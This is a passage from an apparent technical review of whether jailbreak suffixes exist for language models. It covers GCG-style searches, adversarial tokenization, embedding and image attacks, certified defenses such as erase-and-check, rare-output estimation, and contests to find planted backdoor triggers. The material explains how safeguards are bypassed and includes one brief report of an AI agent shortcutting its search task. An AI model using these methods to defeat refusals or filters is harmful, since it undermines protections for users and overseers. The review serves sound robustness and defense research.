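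In the same experiments, the estimate of b was about five times as high for the chat model as for the base model, which had not had safety training. This is a hint that safety training may partly undermine itself. Wolf and colleagues conjecture, but do not establish, that training on human feedback makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to distinguish, which would shorten the prompts needed to bring it out.

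The theorem is less relevant to suffix searches than its fame suggests. It measures prompt length in sentences drawn from the ill-behaved part, so the prompts look like ordinary bad text. For refusals, such a prompt would probably be a series of harmful requests with compliant answers. A chatbot could meet every premise of the theorem and still resist every 20-token suffix of the kind GCG looks for, in which case a search would find no successful suffix because none existed.

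### Counting suffixes

A simpler argument is based on the number of possible suffixes. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000²⁰, or about 2²⁹⁹, suffixes of 20 tokens. Suppose each works with probability 2⁻⁶⁰, or roughly one in 10¹⁸, independently of the others. Then about 2²³⁹ of them work, and the chance that none does is negligible. Under these assumptions, working suffixes start to appear at a length of about four tokens, where the expected number is 0.9, and at five tokens the expected number is 29,000.

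Even if adversarial prompts exist, finding one by random guessing takes about 10¹⁸ tries. If the 256,000 queries of a standard GCG run were random guesses, they would have about one chance in 4.5 trillion of finding one.

The weak point is the assumption of independence, because one set of weights processes every suffix and the outcomes are therefore correlated. In an extreme case, a model might decide whether to refuse from the request alone and ignore the suffix, so that either every suffix works or none does. If developers trained a great many such models and one in 2⁶⁰ had a fault that made it comply, the average number of working suffixes per model would still be 2²³⁹, but practically every model would have none. The average is the same with or without independence, so it can't be used to determine whether a given model has a working suffix.

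Llama-2 isn't at that extreme, since GCG suffixes often succeeded against it. But the counting argument still requires knowing the fraction of suffixes that work on a given request, which nobody has measured. For a language model, this fraction could be exactly zero. A developer could crudely achieve this by deleting the last 20 tokens of every message before the model processes it, though this would also ruin most honest messages.

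### Outputs that no prompt can produce

The vast number of prompts also doesn't guarantee that every output is reachable. Besides their NP-completeness result, Yu and colleagues proved that prompts made of real tokens are incomplete. For some lists of queries, no transformer can give every possible list of answers if a single prompt must serve all the queries and its length can grow only polynomially with the length of the answers. The proof uses two queries whose outputs become more alike as the prompt gets longer and makes up more of the text, so the model can't give two very different answers with high probability.

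Counting also limits an attacker who needs a prompt to work on only one request. There are about 2¹⁴⁹⁷ possible answers of 100 tokens, and a given suffix can raise at most two of them to a probability of at least one half. The 2²⁹⁹ suffixes of 20 tokens can therefore make at most 2³⁰⁰ answers that likely, or about one in 2¹¹⁹⁷. Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this limit and show that a short prompt's effect on the average loss per token shrinks as the answer gets longer.

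This offers defenders limited reassurance, because nearly all of those 100-token answers are gibberish that no attacker wants, and an attacker often needs only a suffix that produces a short harmful opening.

Yu and colleagues also have a result in the other direction. If answers have a maximum length and no query is the beginning of another, someone can choose a transformer's weights so that, for any list of answers, there is a prompt that makes it produce them. The theorems show that prompts can control some transformers almost completely and that this control has limits for all transformers, but they don't show how far prompts can control a particular chatbot.

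### Junk that works

The most convincing proof that adversarial prompts exist is an example. In *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, Rando and Vaiter (2026) looked for adversarial prompts that contain no request. (This is Marco Rando, not the Rando of *Position*.) Each prompt consists only of 100 meaningless tokens, meant to make the model begin its reply with a particular harmful opening.

The search was deliberately very simple. It started with 100 exclamation marks and went through the positions in order. At each position it tried five random tokens and kept the best one if it lowered the token-forcing loss. It used only the probabilities that the model assigned, not gradients. It was allowed up to 100,000 evaluations for each of 50 harmful openings and started from scratch each time.

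| Model | Attack success rate | Average evaluations when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 52% | 49,000 |
| Llama-2 7B chat | 62% | 34,000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 38,000 |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 18,000 |

An attack counted as a success only if a judge model gave the reply full marks for both harmfulness and fitting the chosen opening. The judge scored the replies from every step of the search and the researchers kept the best, so even a judge that made only occasional mistakes had thousands of chances to make one on each opening. These success rates are therefore probably somewhat too high, but they are unlikely to be far off, because for most openings the final string made the model reproduce the opening almost word for word.

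Working strings therefore exist for these four models, at least at 100 tokens and for many of the openings. The study doesn't show how common they are. The search reached them through many small improvements, which shows that the loss slopes down towards them, but they could still be an extremely small share of the 2¹⁴⁹⁷ strings of that length. The failures, such as the 48% on Gemma, could mean either that no working string exists or that the search missed it, as with any failed search.

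Rando and Vaiter call the strings natural backdoors and suggest that they emerged during training. Their evidence is that the models assign the strings far lower probabilities than ordinary text. This is equally consistent with training hardly constraining what a model does with inputs unlike its training data. The low probabilities also make the strings easy to filter out. Rando and Vaiter present the study as a diagnosis rather than a realistic attack. All four models are small by current standards.

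### One text, many token sequences

The same request can reach the model as different token sequences. If the vocabulary contains the necessary pieces, the word "cat" can be split as cat, c + at, ca + t or c + a + t, and each further letter can double the number of splits. Tokenizers always pick the same one, called the canonical tokenization. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck asked what happens if an attacker picks another.

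They first checked whether models still understood the text. On a small set of multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell gradually as the tokenization moved away from the canonical one, so nearby alternatives kept most of the meaning. They then searched for tokenizations of harmful requests that made an agreeable reply likely, without changing any characters in the request.

The replies were scored with StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 on which a high score means the reply gave relevant help. On a standard set of harmful requests, a small Llama-3 model scored 0.02 with the canonical tokenization, 0.07 with a GCG suffix and 0.28 with an adversarial tokenization. For OLMo-2, the scores were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.21. On Gemma-2, adversarial tokenization did slightly worse than GCG, with 0.15 against 0.17.

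Geh and colleagues attribute this to the difference in scale between pretraining and safety training. Pretraining uses so much text that a model's understanding of a word extends to its unusual tokenizations, while safety training is much smaller and its effects may not extend that far. That would also explain why a model can understand a request yet fail to refuse it.

The finding enlarges the set of inputs that a claim of true robustness has to cover. A tester who had checked every text of a given length would still have missed most token sequences. Ordinary chatbot users can't send these other sequences, because the tokenizer always converts their text to the canonical version. The attack needs direct access to tokens, which anyone who downloads an open model has. The figure of 2²⁹⁹ suffixes is therefore too high for someone who can only type, because it includes sequences that the tokenizer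 never produces.

A service that accepts tokens can convert them to text and back. Geh and colleagues point out that this loses information if two different tokens print as the same text. They counted 8,381 such pairs in Gemma-2's vocabulary and 309,862 in Llama-3's.

### Trying every suffix

The most direct way to show that no adversarial suffix exists is to try them all. Running a model takes about two floating-point operations per parameter for each token, so one pass of 100 tokens through an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 × 10¹² operations. The table multiplies this by the number of possible suffixes from a 32,000-token vocabulary and gives the time on a single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

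| Suffix length | Number of suffixes | FLOPs | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 32,000 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 2 minutes |
| 2 tokens | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 47 days |
| 3 tokens | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 years |
| 4 tokens | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁰ | 130 million years |
| 20 tokens | 1.3 × 10⁹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁰² | 10⁸⁰ years |

A university laboratory could test every two-token suffix. Testing every three-token suffix would take a thousand chips about four years. Storing the computations for the request, which is the same every time, could make both searches several times faster. Both would take longer on Llama-3, because its 128,256 tokens allow 16 times as many two-token suffixes and 64 times as many three-token suffixes as a vocabulary a quarter that size.

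An exhaustive search settles the question for only one request and one target opening, because a single pass gives only the token-forcing loss. A suffix might fail to produce that opening and still lead to a harmful reply that begins differently. The result also doesn't apply to longer suffixes. In the counting example above, an exhaustive search would almost certainly find nothing at two or three tokens, even though there were 2²³⁹ working suffixes at 20. Brute force is more useful for finding suffixes than for ruling them out, and Carlini and colleagues used it on the small model GPT-2 to create test problems with known solutions.

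### Proofs that cover every suffix at once

Some defenses come with a proof that takes the place of the search. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, call theirs erase-and-check. It needs a safety filter, which is a program that labels a prompt as harmful or safe. To protect against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
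2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, and repeat until 20 tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter labels any of these 21 versions as harmful.

The guarantee holds because, when an attacker adds a suffix of at most 20 tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. If the filter flags the original request as harmful, the procedure rejects the prompt, whatever the suffix was.

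The guarantee covers only harmful requests that the filter flags when they have no suffix. A filter built from Llama-2 flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a smaller model that Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned for the task, flagged all 120 of its harmful test requests. For those 120 requests, none of the 2²⁹⁹ possible suffixes gets past the procedure, a result that would be practically impossible according to the counting argument.

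The same filter was easy to fool without the procedure. Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack it, and 12 adversarial tokens cut its detection rate from 100% to zero. So adding a simple loop to a fragile filter can produce a system robust within the limits of the proof. This doesn't contradict the mixture theorem, because the procedure replaces the model's reply with a rejection that no amount of villainous text can influence.

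However, the guarantee doesn't cover a suffix of 21 tokens. It also doesn't cover a role-play that expresses the request in words the filter doesn't recognize as harmful, since the guarantee applies only to requests that the filter catches in plain form.

The drawback is that each harmless request goes through the filter many times, and any pass can wrongly flag it. With up to 20 tokens erased, the procedure wrongly rejected about 3% of safe prompts with the Llama-2 filter and 2% with DistilBERT. Those prompts were easy to judge, since ChatGPT wrote them, they averaged about 15 tokens, and a typical one asked about supply and demand. Real messages are harder. If a programmer asks "How do I kill a child process in Linux?", erasing the last three words leaves "How do I kill a child", which looks harmful.

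Protecting against tokens elsewhere in the prompt takes far more computation. For a prompt of 40 tokens, erase-and-check needs 21 filter runs against a 20-token suffix. If the attacker may insert the 20 tokens as one block anywhere in the prompt, it needs about 600. If the attacker may scatter them, erase-and-check must try every way of deleting up to 20 of the 40 tokens, which takes about 600 billion runs. In the experiments, DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds per prompt against two scattered tokens and 28 seconds against six. Kumar and colleagues also tested a faster version that checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It caught over 90% of GCG's suffixes but has no guarantee.

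### Smoothing and its assumptions

Randomized smoothing, the most successful kind of certificate for image classifiers, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions. If an attacker can change the image only slightly, the noisy copies look almost the same as before, and the vote provably can't flip. But *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that adding a little Gaussian noise to a token has no meaning, and instead hides random parts of the prompt from the model's attention layers. Other methods delete tokens or change characters.

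Majority voting works poorly against adversarial suffixes. Kumar and colleagues adapted it to reject a prompt only if the filter labels most of the shortened versions as harmful. They proved that with up to 20 erased tokens, this method can never certify protection against a suffix longer than 10 tokens, because all or part of a longer suffix remains in too many of the versions. Erase-and-check does better because it rejects a prompt if the filter labels even one version as harmful. It can be this strict because attackers have no reason to make safe requests look harmful.

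SmoothLLM, a smoothing defense for chatbots, randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the replies. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) gives a certificate for SmoothLLM that assumes a jailbreak survives with probability at most ε once the defense has changed at least k characters of the attacker's suffix.

The guarantee's strength comes almost entirely from this assumption. With 11 copies that all have enough changed characters, a jailbreak with a 5% chance of surviving in each copy wins the vote about 6 times in a million, while one with a 60% chance wins 75% of the time. GCG suffixes are usually fragile, but GCG doesn't optimize for sturdiness. An attacker who knows about the defense would look for sturdy suffixes. The certificate can't rule out that such a suffix exists, because its threat model excludes attackers who adapt their suffix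 to the altered copies.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyzes smoothing defenses in general theoretically and proposes one that works even with closed models. The strength of any such guarantee depends on whether the proof covers every suffix up to some length, as with erase-and-check, or only suffixes that satisfy certain assumptions about their behavior.

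### Estimating very small probabilities

When a proof isn't available, researchers can try to estimate how rare bad outputs are, but simple sampling gives only a weak bound. After a million harmless replies in a row, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of a harmful one is below about 3 in a million. A popular chatbot writes many more than a million replies, so it could still produce harmful ones.

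Importance sampling is the standard way around this. The tester draws samples from an altered distribution in which the rare event is common, and corrects for the alteration. Suppose the alteration makes harmful replies 100,000 times more likely, so that they appear in 10% of samples. The tester then gives each harmful reply a weight of 1/100,000, so perhaps a few hundred samples are enough to estimate a rate of one in a million.

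*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Wu and Hilton, estimates how often a model's most likely next token is a particular one when the inputs are drawn at random. This is close to the fraction of inputs that work, which is the number missing from the counting argument. Two of their methods search for inputs that produce the token and reweight them, while two others extrapolate from the model's internal activations. A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), tests such methods on probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

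Other papers keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often random word choice leads to a bad reply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of the model by steering its activations, and can estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, adjust the model's weights until the event becomes common. They tested this on GPT-2 and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, using events with separately established probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷, estimates from 128 GPT-2 samples were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability in 95% of runs. In their most easily verified tests, the method was over 800 times as efficient as simple sampling at such probabilities, even counting the work of adjusting the weights.

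These methods still depend on search, because to make a rare event common, the tester has to find the ways it can happen. If the altered model produces one kind of harmful reply but misses another, the estimate will usually be too low, with no warning. Yang and colleagues treat this as a central difficulty. They also tested a rival method that explores outputs by making small local changes. It found no examples of events with known probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, which would have made the model look very safe to a tester who didn't know those probabilities.

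Estimates over a range of prompts also depend on the distribution of prompts the tester assumes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each of a set of test queries is to produce a bad output, then extrapolates from the worst of them to the much larger number of queries a deployed model will receive. This works if future queries resemble past ones, which is reasonable to expect from ordinary users but not from someone running GCG. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines its distribution of prompts explicitly and tests its method on ten open models and some commercial ones. Its estimates agree with simple sampling where both are possible, but it makes no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

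Even a perfect estimate of how rare working suffixes are could fall far short of showing that none exist. If only one 20-token suffix in a billion worked on a given request, about 2²⁶⁹ suffixes would still work. The fraction in the counting example, 2⁻⁶⁰, is another billion times smaller, far below anything these methods have measured.

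## Testing attacks on problems with a known answer

Theorems and counting can't settle whether a particular chatbot has an adversarial suffix, so anyone who searches for one doesn't know whether it exists. But researchers can test a search method on problems that they know have solutions. If the method misses most of those solutions, its failure to find a suffix for a chatbot is poor evidence that the chatbot is robust.

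### Problems that brute force had already solved

Before they ran such a test, Carlini and colleagues had results that seemed to show safety training was effective. ARCA, the stronger of their two attacks, goes through the token positions one at a time, estimates the loss for every possible replacement and then computes it exactly for the most promising few. GBDA replaces each token with probabilities over the vocabulary, improves these by gradient descent and then samples real tokens from them. With the adversarial tokens after the question, ARCA got a toxic phrase from Vicuna 8% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-2 and 61% for LLaMA, neither of which had safety training. GBDA succeeded 1% of the time on Vicuna, 16% on GPT-2 and 10% on LLaMA.

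They then used GPT-2 to build test problems, adapting a method that Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed in 2022 for checking attacks in general:

1. Take a piece of text from Wikipedia, such as "Barack".
2. Put a great many different token sequences in front of it and record how GPT-2 continues each time. If there are too many sequences to try them all, use a million random ones.
3. Choose the rarest continuation as the target. After "Barack" the next token is nearly always "Obama", but if the sequence in front is "The first name [", GPT-2 is likely to close the bracket.
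4. Ask the attack to find a sequence that produces the target.

About one sequence in a million produced the chosen target. Brute force had already found at least one solution to every problem, and an attack got credit for finding that solution or any other. The researchers allowed between 2 and 20 free tokens and averaged the results over eight sets of problems. Because the scores were low, they also tried giving the attacks extra tokens.

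| Free tokens | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as brute force used | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Blind guessing can solve problems like these. If one sequence in a million works, a million random guesses have a 63% chance of including one that does. Even 256,000 guesses, the number of queries in a standard GCG run, have a 23% chance. (The true rate may be a little lower than one in a million, since the researchers deliberately picked the rarest continuation they saw.)

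Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would get harmful output from aligned models. Their evidence was that existing text attacks had failed on problems with a known answer, and that their own image attacks had worked on similar models. GCG confirmed the conjecture in July 2023, when it got past Llama-2's refusals more than half the time.

### How much a failed search should change one's mind

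Suppose a tester thinks beforehand that a model is robust with probability r, meaning that no working input of the kind the attack looks for exists. Let q be the attack's detection power, the probability that it finds a working input if there is one. If the attack finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

P(robust | nothing found) = r / (r + (1 − r)(1 − q))

The table shows the result for a tester who starts at even odds and for a more skeptical one who starts at 10%.

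| Detection power | Belief in robustness, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (GBDA on the GPT-2 problems) | 51% | 10% |
| 11% (ARCA) | 53% | 11% |
| 31% (ARCA with ten times the tokens) | 59% | 14% |
| 90% | 91% | 53% |
| 99% | 99% | 92% |

ARCA misses so many existing solutions that its failure to find one should barely change either tester's view of whether one exists. If an attack that finds 90% of existing solutions also failed, the first tester would be largely convinced that there is none, but the second would still be undecided.

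Running a weak attack repeatedly helps only if different runs solve different problems. If ARCA's 11% success rate means that every problem has an 11% chance of being solved on each run, 20 runs would solve about 90% of them. If ARCA always solves the same easy 11%, another 19 runs would add nothing. The truth is probably in between, since Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG runs from the same starting text end in different places.

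An attack's detection power varies from problem to problem, so dividing a success rate by it doesn't reliably give the share of test cases that have a solution. ARCA succeeded 8% of the time on Vicuna, and dividing that by 11.1% would imply that 72% of Vicuna's test cases have a solution. But the same division for GPT-2 gives over 700%, which is impossible. ARCA must be far better at getting toxic phrases out of GPT-2 than at solving the brute-force problems, presumably because many more than one sequence in a million will produce a toxic phrase. The 53% therefore applies only to a model whose adversarial prompts, if it has any, are about as hard to find as the solutions in the test. A null result is stronger evidence against such prompts if they would be more common than those solutions, and even weaker evidence if they would be rarer.

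### Forcing a model to write ten random tokens

*Claudini* (2026) describes a test that needs no brute force. The target is a string of ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and the search chooses all 15 tokens of the prompt. A solution should exist because 15 tokens are enough for the target and a short instruction to repeat it. Random targets also prevent a search from scoring well by exploiting the target's meaning.

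The researchers ran 33 published methods, including GCG and many of its descendants, with 10¹⁷ FLOPs per target. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that pays for roughly 290,000 forward passes, slightly more than a standard GCG run makes. They also had AI agents write new search algorithms. The agents could read the code and results of the old methods, and each new attempt joined the pool. These are the losses for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, on targets that the agents had not seen:

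| Search | Token-forcing loss | Equivalent probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest earlier method, a GCG variant | 4.02 | 2% |
| The same method after automatic tuning | 2.45 | 9% |
| Best optimizer by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 77% |
| Best optimizer by Kimi K2.6 | 0.24 | 79% |
| GPT-5.5's search, started from the target | 0.04 | 96% |

The probabilities assume that the losses are averages over the ten target tokens. The losses only make sense as averages, because guessing uniformly from Llama-2's vocabulary would give a loss of 10.4 per token, or 104 summed over the whole target, and even the worst of the 33 methods had a loss below 15 on that model.

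Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 noticed that the input had room for the target, so it started its search with the target already in the input. The researchers told it to stop and reasonably left that run out of their main comparison, because they were looking for better search algorithms. But for judging failed searches, that run's loss is the most useful number in the table. It shows that nearly perfect inputs exist for Qwen, so the best earlier method's loss of 4.02 was due entirely to the search method. A tester who relied on that method would have wrongly concluded that Qwen can't be made to write these strings.

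The agents' progress was uneven across models. On Llama-2, the best of the agents' optimizers tested on new targets had a loss of 3.97. A tuned version of ordinary GCG did better, with a loss of 3.05, or a probability of about 5% per token. Llama-2 is the model that appears most often in studies of suffixes, and even the best of these searches fails the test on it at this budget. The run that started from the target used Qwen, so the evidence that a solution exists for Llama-2 is the general argument that a prompt can ask a model to repeat something.

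### Whether these tests resemble a jailbreak

Getting GPT-2 to close a bracket is a very different task from jailbreaking a chatbot. A jailbreaker can aim for any of many agreeable openings, all fluent text that the model might plausibly write, whereas a string of random tokens is one exact target that almost nothing in ordinary text leads to. An attack could therefore do badly on random targets and still be good at overcoming refusals.

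PRS, the template-based search that reached 82% on Llama-2 in Boreiko and colleagues' tests, ranks among the lowest methods in *Claudini*, with a loss of 9.82 on the same model, against 4.15 for GCG. *Claudini* removed the template and the other jailbreak-specific parts of PRS to compare pure optimizers, and it warns that a low rank in its test doesn't make a method weak.

The opposite error is also possible, because an attack can force a model to begin its response with the intended words and still not get a harmful answer. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes trying to jailbreak a Llama-2 chat model this way. The model often agreed to help, as the search had forced it to, then wrote that it was only joking and refused. Sometimes it refused even after starting on the task.

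Still, attacks that do better on these tests also seem to do better against real safeguards. GCG had an average loss of 4.43 on random targets across five models, compared with 7.11 for ARCA and 11.01 for GBDA (lower is better). GCG and ARCA also beat GBDA against models with safety training. The optimizers that agents developed on random targets then beat older ones at prompt injection against a model hardened to resist it. Failure on these tests is more informative than success. If an attack can't find inputs that a million random guesses probably would, we have little reason to trust it on a harder problem. But an attack that can make a model output random tokens may still fail on a harder problem for reasons unrelated to optimization.

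### Contests to find planted triggers

Researchers can also guarantee that a solution exists by planting one. They train a model to misbehave when the prompt contains a secret string, called a trigger, and challenge others to find it.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest of this kind held at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. The organizers planted 1,000 triggers in Pythia, a family of open models, with ten triggers for each of 100 target strings, such as damaging computer commands. Contestants received the model's weights, all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80 within two days of computing on one high-end GPU. They were scored on how closely the model's output matched the targets and, separately, on how closely their strings matched the planted triggers. Both scores measure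 text overlap, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Producing the targets | Matching the planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| GCG, original code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

The two GCG rows show that GCG can fail even when working triggers exist, depending on the implementation. Every target had at least ten triggers, but the original code produced almost none of the targets, while the winning team's version produced nearly all of them. That team, Straznickas and colleagues, changed the loss to concentrate on the least likely target token, since one wrong token is enough to make the reply diverge from the target. Tuning GCG's settings cut the average time per target from 120 seconds to 17. The team also had known triggers for other targets, which an ordinary attacker lacks. Starting the search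 from one of these made it much faster, even when the targets were unrelated, and sometimes one to three steps were enough. They suspect that the planting process connected the triggers inside the model, but they don't know how.

Nobody recovered the planted triggers. The best matching score was 0.167, and random sentences of a similar kind score between 0.14 and 0.17 because they share a few words with the real triggers by chance. The winners submitted 20 strings for each of the 80 targets, or roughly 1,600 in total. Nearly all of these strings worked, but the organizers had intended none of them. When the winners started GCG from the triggers that the organizers had revealed, it stayed at only about a third of them. From the rest, it moved to a neighboring string with a lower loss, so a search that minimizes the loss can't be expected to end at the planted string.

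*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input* (2026) cites the gap between the two scores as a reason to doubt that auditors can rely on such methods. This doubt is reasonable for an auditor who wants to know what somebody planted, but an attacker only needs a string that works. The gap also shows how much these searches depend on many strings working. If the planted triggers had been the only strings that worked, as in the model with one secret string, the winning team would probably have produced almost none of the targets.

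A contest in 2024 came closer to real jailbreaking. For it, Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) trained five copies of Llama-2 to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt ended with a secret string, different for each copy. Twelve teams looked for strings of 5 to 15 tokens that would make the replies as harmful as possible. A second model scored the replies, with lower scores for more harmful ones. Summed over the five copies, the planted strings scored −37.7 and requests with no string scored 12.0. The best team reached −33.4, which is 91% of the way from the no-string score to the planted-string score. The third-best reached −20.4, or 65%. The bottom three teams scored between 9.1 and 12.7. Judged by those three results alone, the five models would have looked nearly robust, even though each had a universal jailbreak built in.

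The runner-up recovered one planted string exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. On one of the five model copies, the winning team found a string that shared no tokens with the planted one and produced more harmful replies. One other team also beat the planted string on that copy, but no team did on the other four.

Both of these teams compared the five copies' token embeddings. Because all the copies came from the same base model, a token whose embedding differed unusually between them was probably part of a trigger. For four of the copies, this cut the winners' list of candidates from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62. With 50 candidates there are about 300 million strings of five tokens, compared with 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary. The runner-up also guessed missing pieces of English words after the organizers hinted that some triggers were readable. Rando and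 colleagues acknowledge that nobody is likely to have such related models in practice. The third-best team combined a genetic algorithm with GCG and did not compare the copies, so its 65% is probably the better guide to what search alone could do.

Other ways of finding triggers also rely on traces of the planting. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, get models to output memorized poisoned training examples, then use these to reconstruct the trigger. Detecting a backdoor is easier than identifying its trigger. In a language-model round described in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), two teams ranked every backdoored model above every clean one. These methods don't help much with ordinary adversarial suffixes, which nobody planted and which may not leave such traces.

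In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street set a harder puzzle, in which contestants knew neither the trigger nor the hidden behavior, so they had no target for a token-forcing loss. The puzzle used a small warm-up model and three versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, an entrant's account that includes the firm's summary of the results, about 15 people solved the warm-up, three solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two. The warm-up's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often reacted to any mention of pi, which made the trigger easier to find.

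The first large model's trigger was a starting grid for the Game of Life, a simulation on a board of cells. In *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, an entrant who found the trigger describes failing to find it with greedy searches or by studying the model's internal activations. On the last day, the entrant compared the model's weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3. Many of the tokens most affected by the changes contained a capital O or a period, the symbols for live and dead cells. Another language model guessed the rest.

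## Attacks on embeddings succeed where token attacks fail: what the gap shows

Known-answer tests can show that a search is weak, but their targets are random strings and planted triggers, and overcoming a refusal may be easier or harder than reaching those targets. Another way to test the searches is to keep the harmful requests but let the attacker feed the model embeddings with any numerical values instead of choosing tokens. These attacks nearly always work, even on models that token attacks often fail to break. Working token sequences that the searches missed may also exist, but the success of embedding attacks does not prove it.

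### How an embedding attack works

An embedding attack tries to make the model begin with the same agreeable opening that a suffix search targets. The attacker places one or more extra embeddings after the harmful request, computes the gradient of the token-forcing loss for every number in them, and moves each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the six-token example that illustrated GCG, the embedding at the first suffix position was (0, 0) and its gradient was (−0.4, 0.3). With a step size of 0.1, the embedding moves to (0.1, −0.1) and the loss should fall from 4.0 to about 3.93. The attacker can use this embedding even though no token has it. The attacker then computes a new gradient and repeats the process. Because the steps are small, the gradient predicts their effect well, as it does for images.

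Only someone who has the model's weights can attack its embeddings this way. Computing the gradient requires the weights, and a chat service accepts only text, which its software converts into the embeddings of real tokens. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) points out two partial exceptions: some systems that look up documents pass them to the model as vectors instead of text, and models that accept images similarly receive them as vectors.

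In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) tested embedding attacks on Llama-2, Vicuna, Mistral and Llama Guard, all with about 7 billion parameters. They used harmful requests collected by Zou and colleagues and counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. With a separate attack for each request, they got at least one such reply to every request on three of the models, and to at least 99.4% of requests on Vicuna. The target opening appeared after nine steps on average, whereas a standard GCG run takes 500. The same kind of attack later got past circuit breakers, a defense that had resisted many token attacks.

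The near-perfect rates depend on giving the attack several chances per request. On Llama-2, the rate was 68.5% when Schwinn and colleagues counted only the first reply that began with the target, and 100% when they counted replies from every step. Checking replies against a list of refusal phrases also doesn't distinguish harmful answers from nonsense, so they ran a toxicity classifier, which gave significantly higher scores to the attacked replies from every model except Vicuna.

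Some embeddings evidently weaken refusals in general. Because an embedding optimized for one request might do little more than encode the opening that the attacker wants, the researchers also trained a single embedding attack on a quarter of the requests and tried it on the rest. On Llama-2, it succeeded on 93.6% of the new requests after 90 steps, compared with 88.8% for fine-tuning the model's weights for 50 steps to remove its safety training.

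They tried the same method on a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The original model answered 34.5% of their questions about the books correctly, and the altered one 3.6%. An embedding attack raised this to 30.9%, again counting a question as answered if any of several replies was right. But asking each question 100 times, with very random word choice and no attack, reached 27.8%. So here the embedding attack revealed knowledge that ordinary text could also bring out, without adversarial tokens.

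### Attacks through images

The image attacks by Carlini and colleagues are a restricted kind of embedding attack. In the models they tested, one network turns the picture into vectors, another converts these into the same format as token embeddings, and the language model processes the result along with the text. An attacker who changes the pixels therefore changes embeddings that don't have to match any token. The attacker needs the model's weights to compute the changes, but anyone who can upload a picture can then use the altered image.

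Image attacks on LLaVA, LLaMA-Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4 succeeded every time. Each attack started from a random image and changed it to make the model output a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The changes were small. The average distance from the starting image was 0.86 on LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 on the other models.

MiniGPT-4 allows a fairly direct comparison with text attacks because its language model is Vicuna with unchanged weights. The text attacks that Carlini and colleagues tried on Vicuna succeeded at most 8% of the time. They conjectured that better text attacks would work, and they were right for Vicuna. GCG later succeeded on 99% of harmful requests to that model, according to figures that Schwinn and colleagues cite.

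### From embeddings to tokens

The claim that some embeddings make the model comply is well supported, but it doesn't follow that a good enough search would find a token sequence that does the same. Token sequences correspond to only a small fraction of all possible embedding sequences, and that fraction may contain none that make the model comply.

The second step would fail for a hypothetical model that refuses every harmful request unless its input embeddings contain a number larger than any in its embedding table. An embedding attack could break this model by making one number large enough, but no text could.

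Tokens correspond to a tiny fraction of the points in embedding space. In Pythia-70M, a small model that Fort studied, an embedding is 512 16-bit numbers, or 8,192 bits, while choosing one of the 50,304 tokens takes fewer than 16 bits. Safety training uses text, so it adjusts the model's behavior only at points that correspond to tokens, and there is no particular reason for the model to refuse anything elsewhere. A model could therefore be very hard to break with text and still be broken by nearly every embedding attack.

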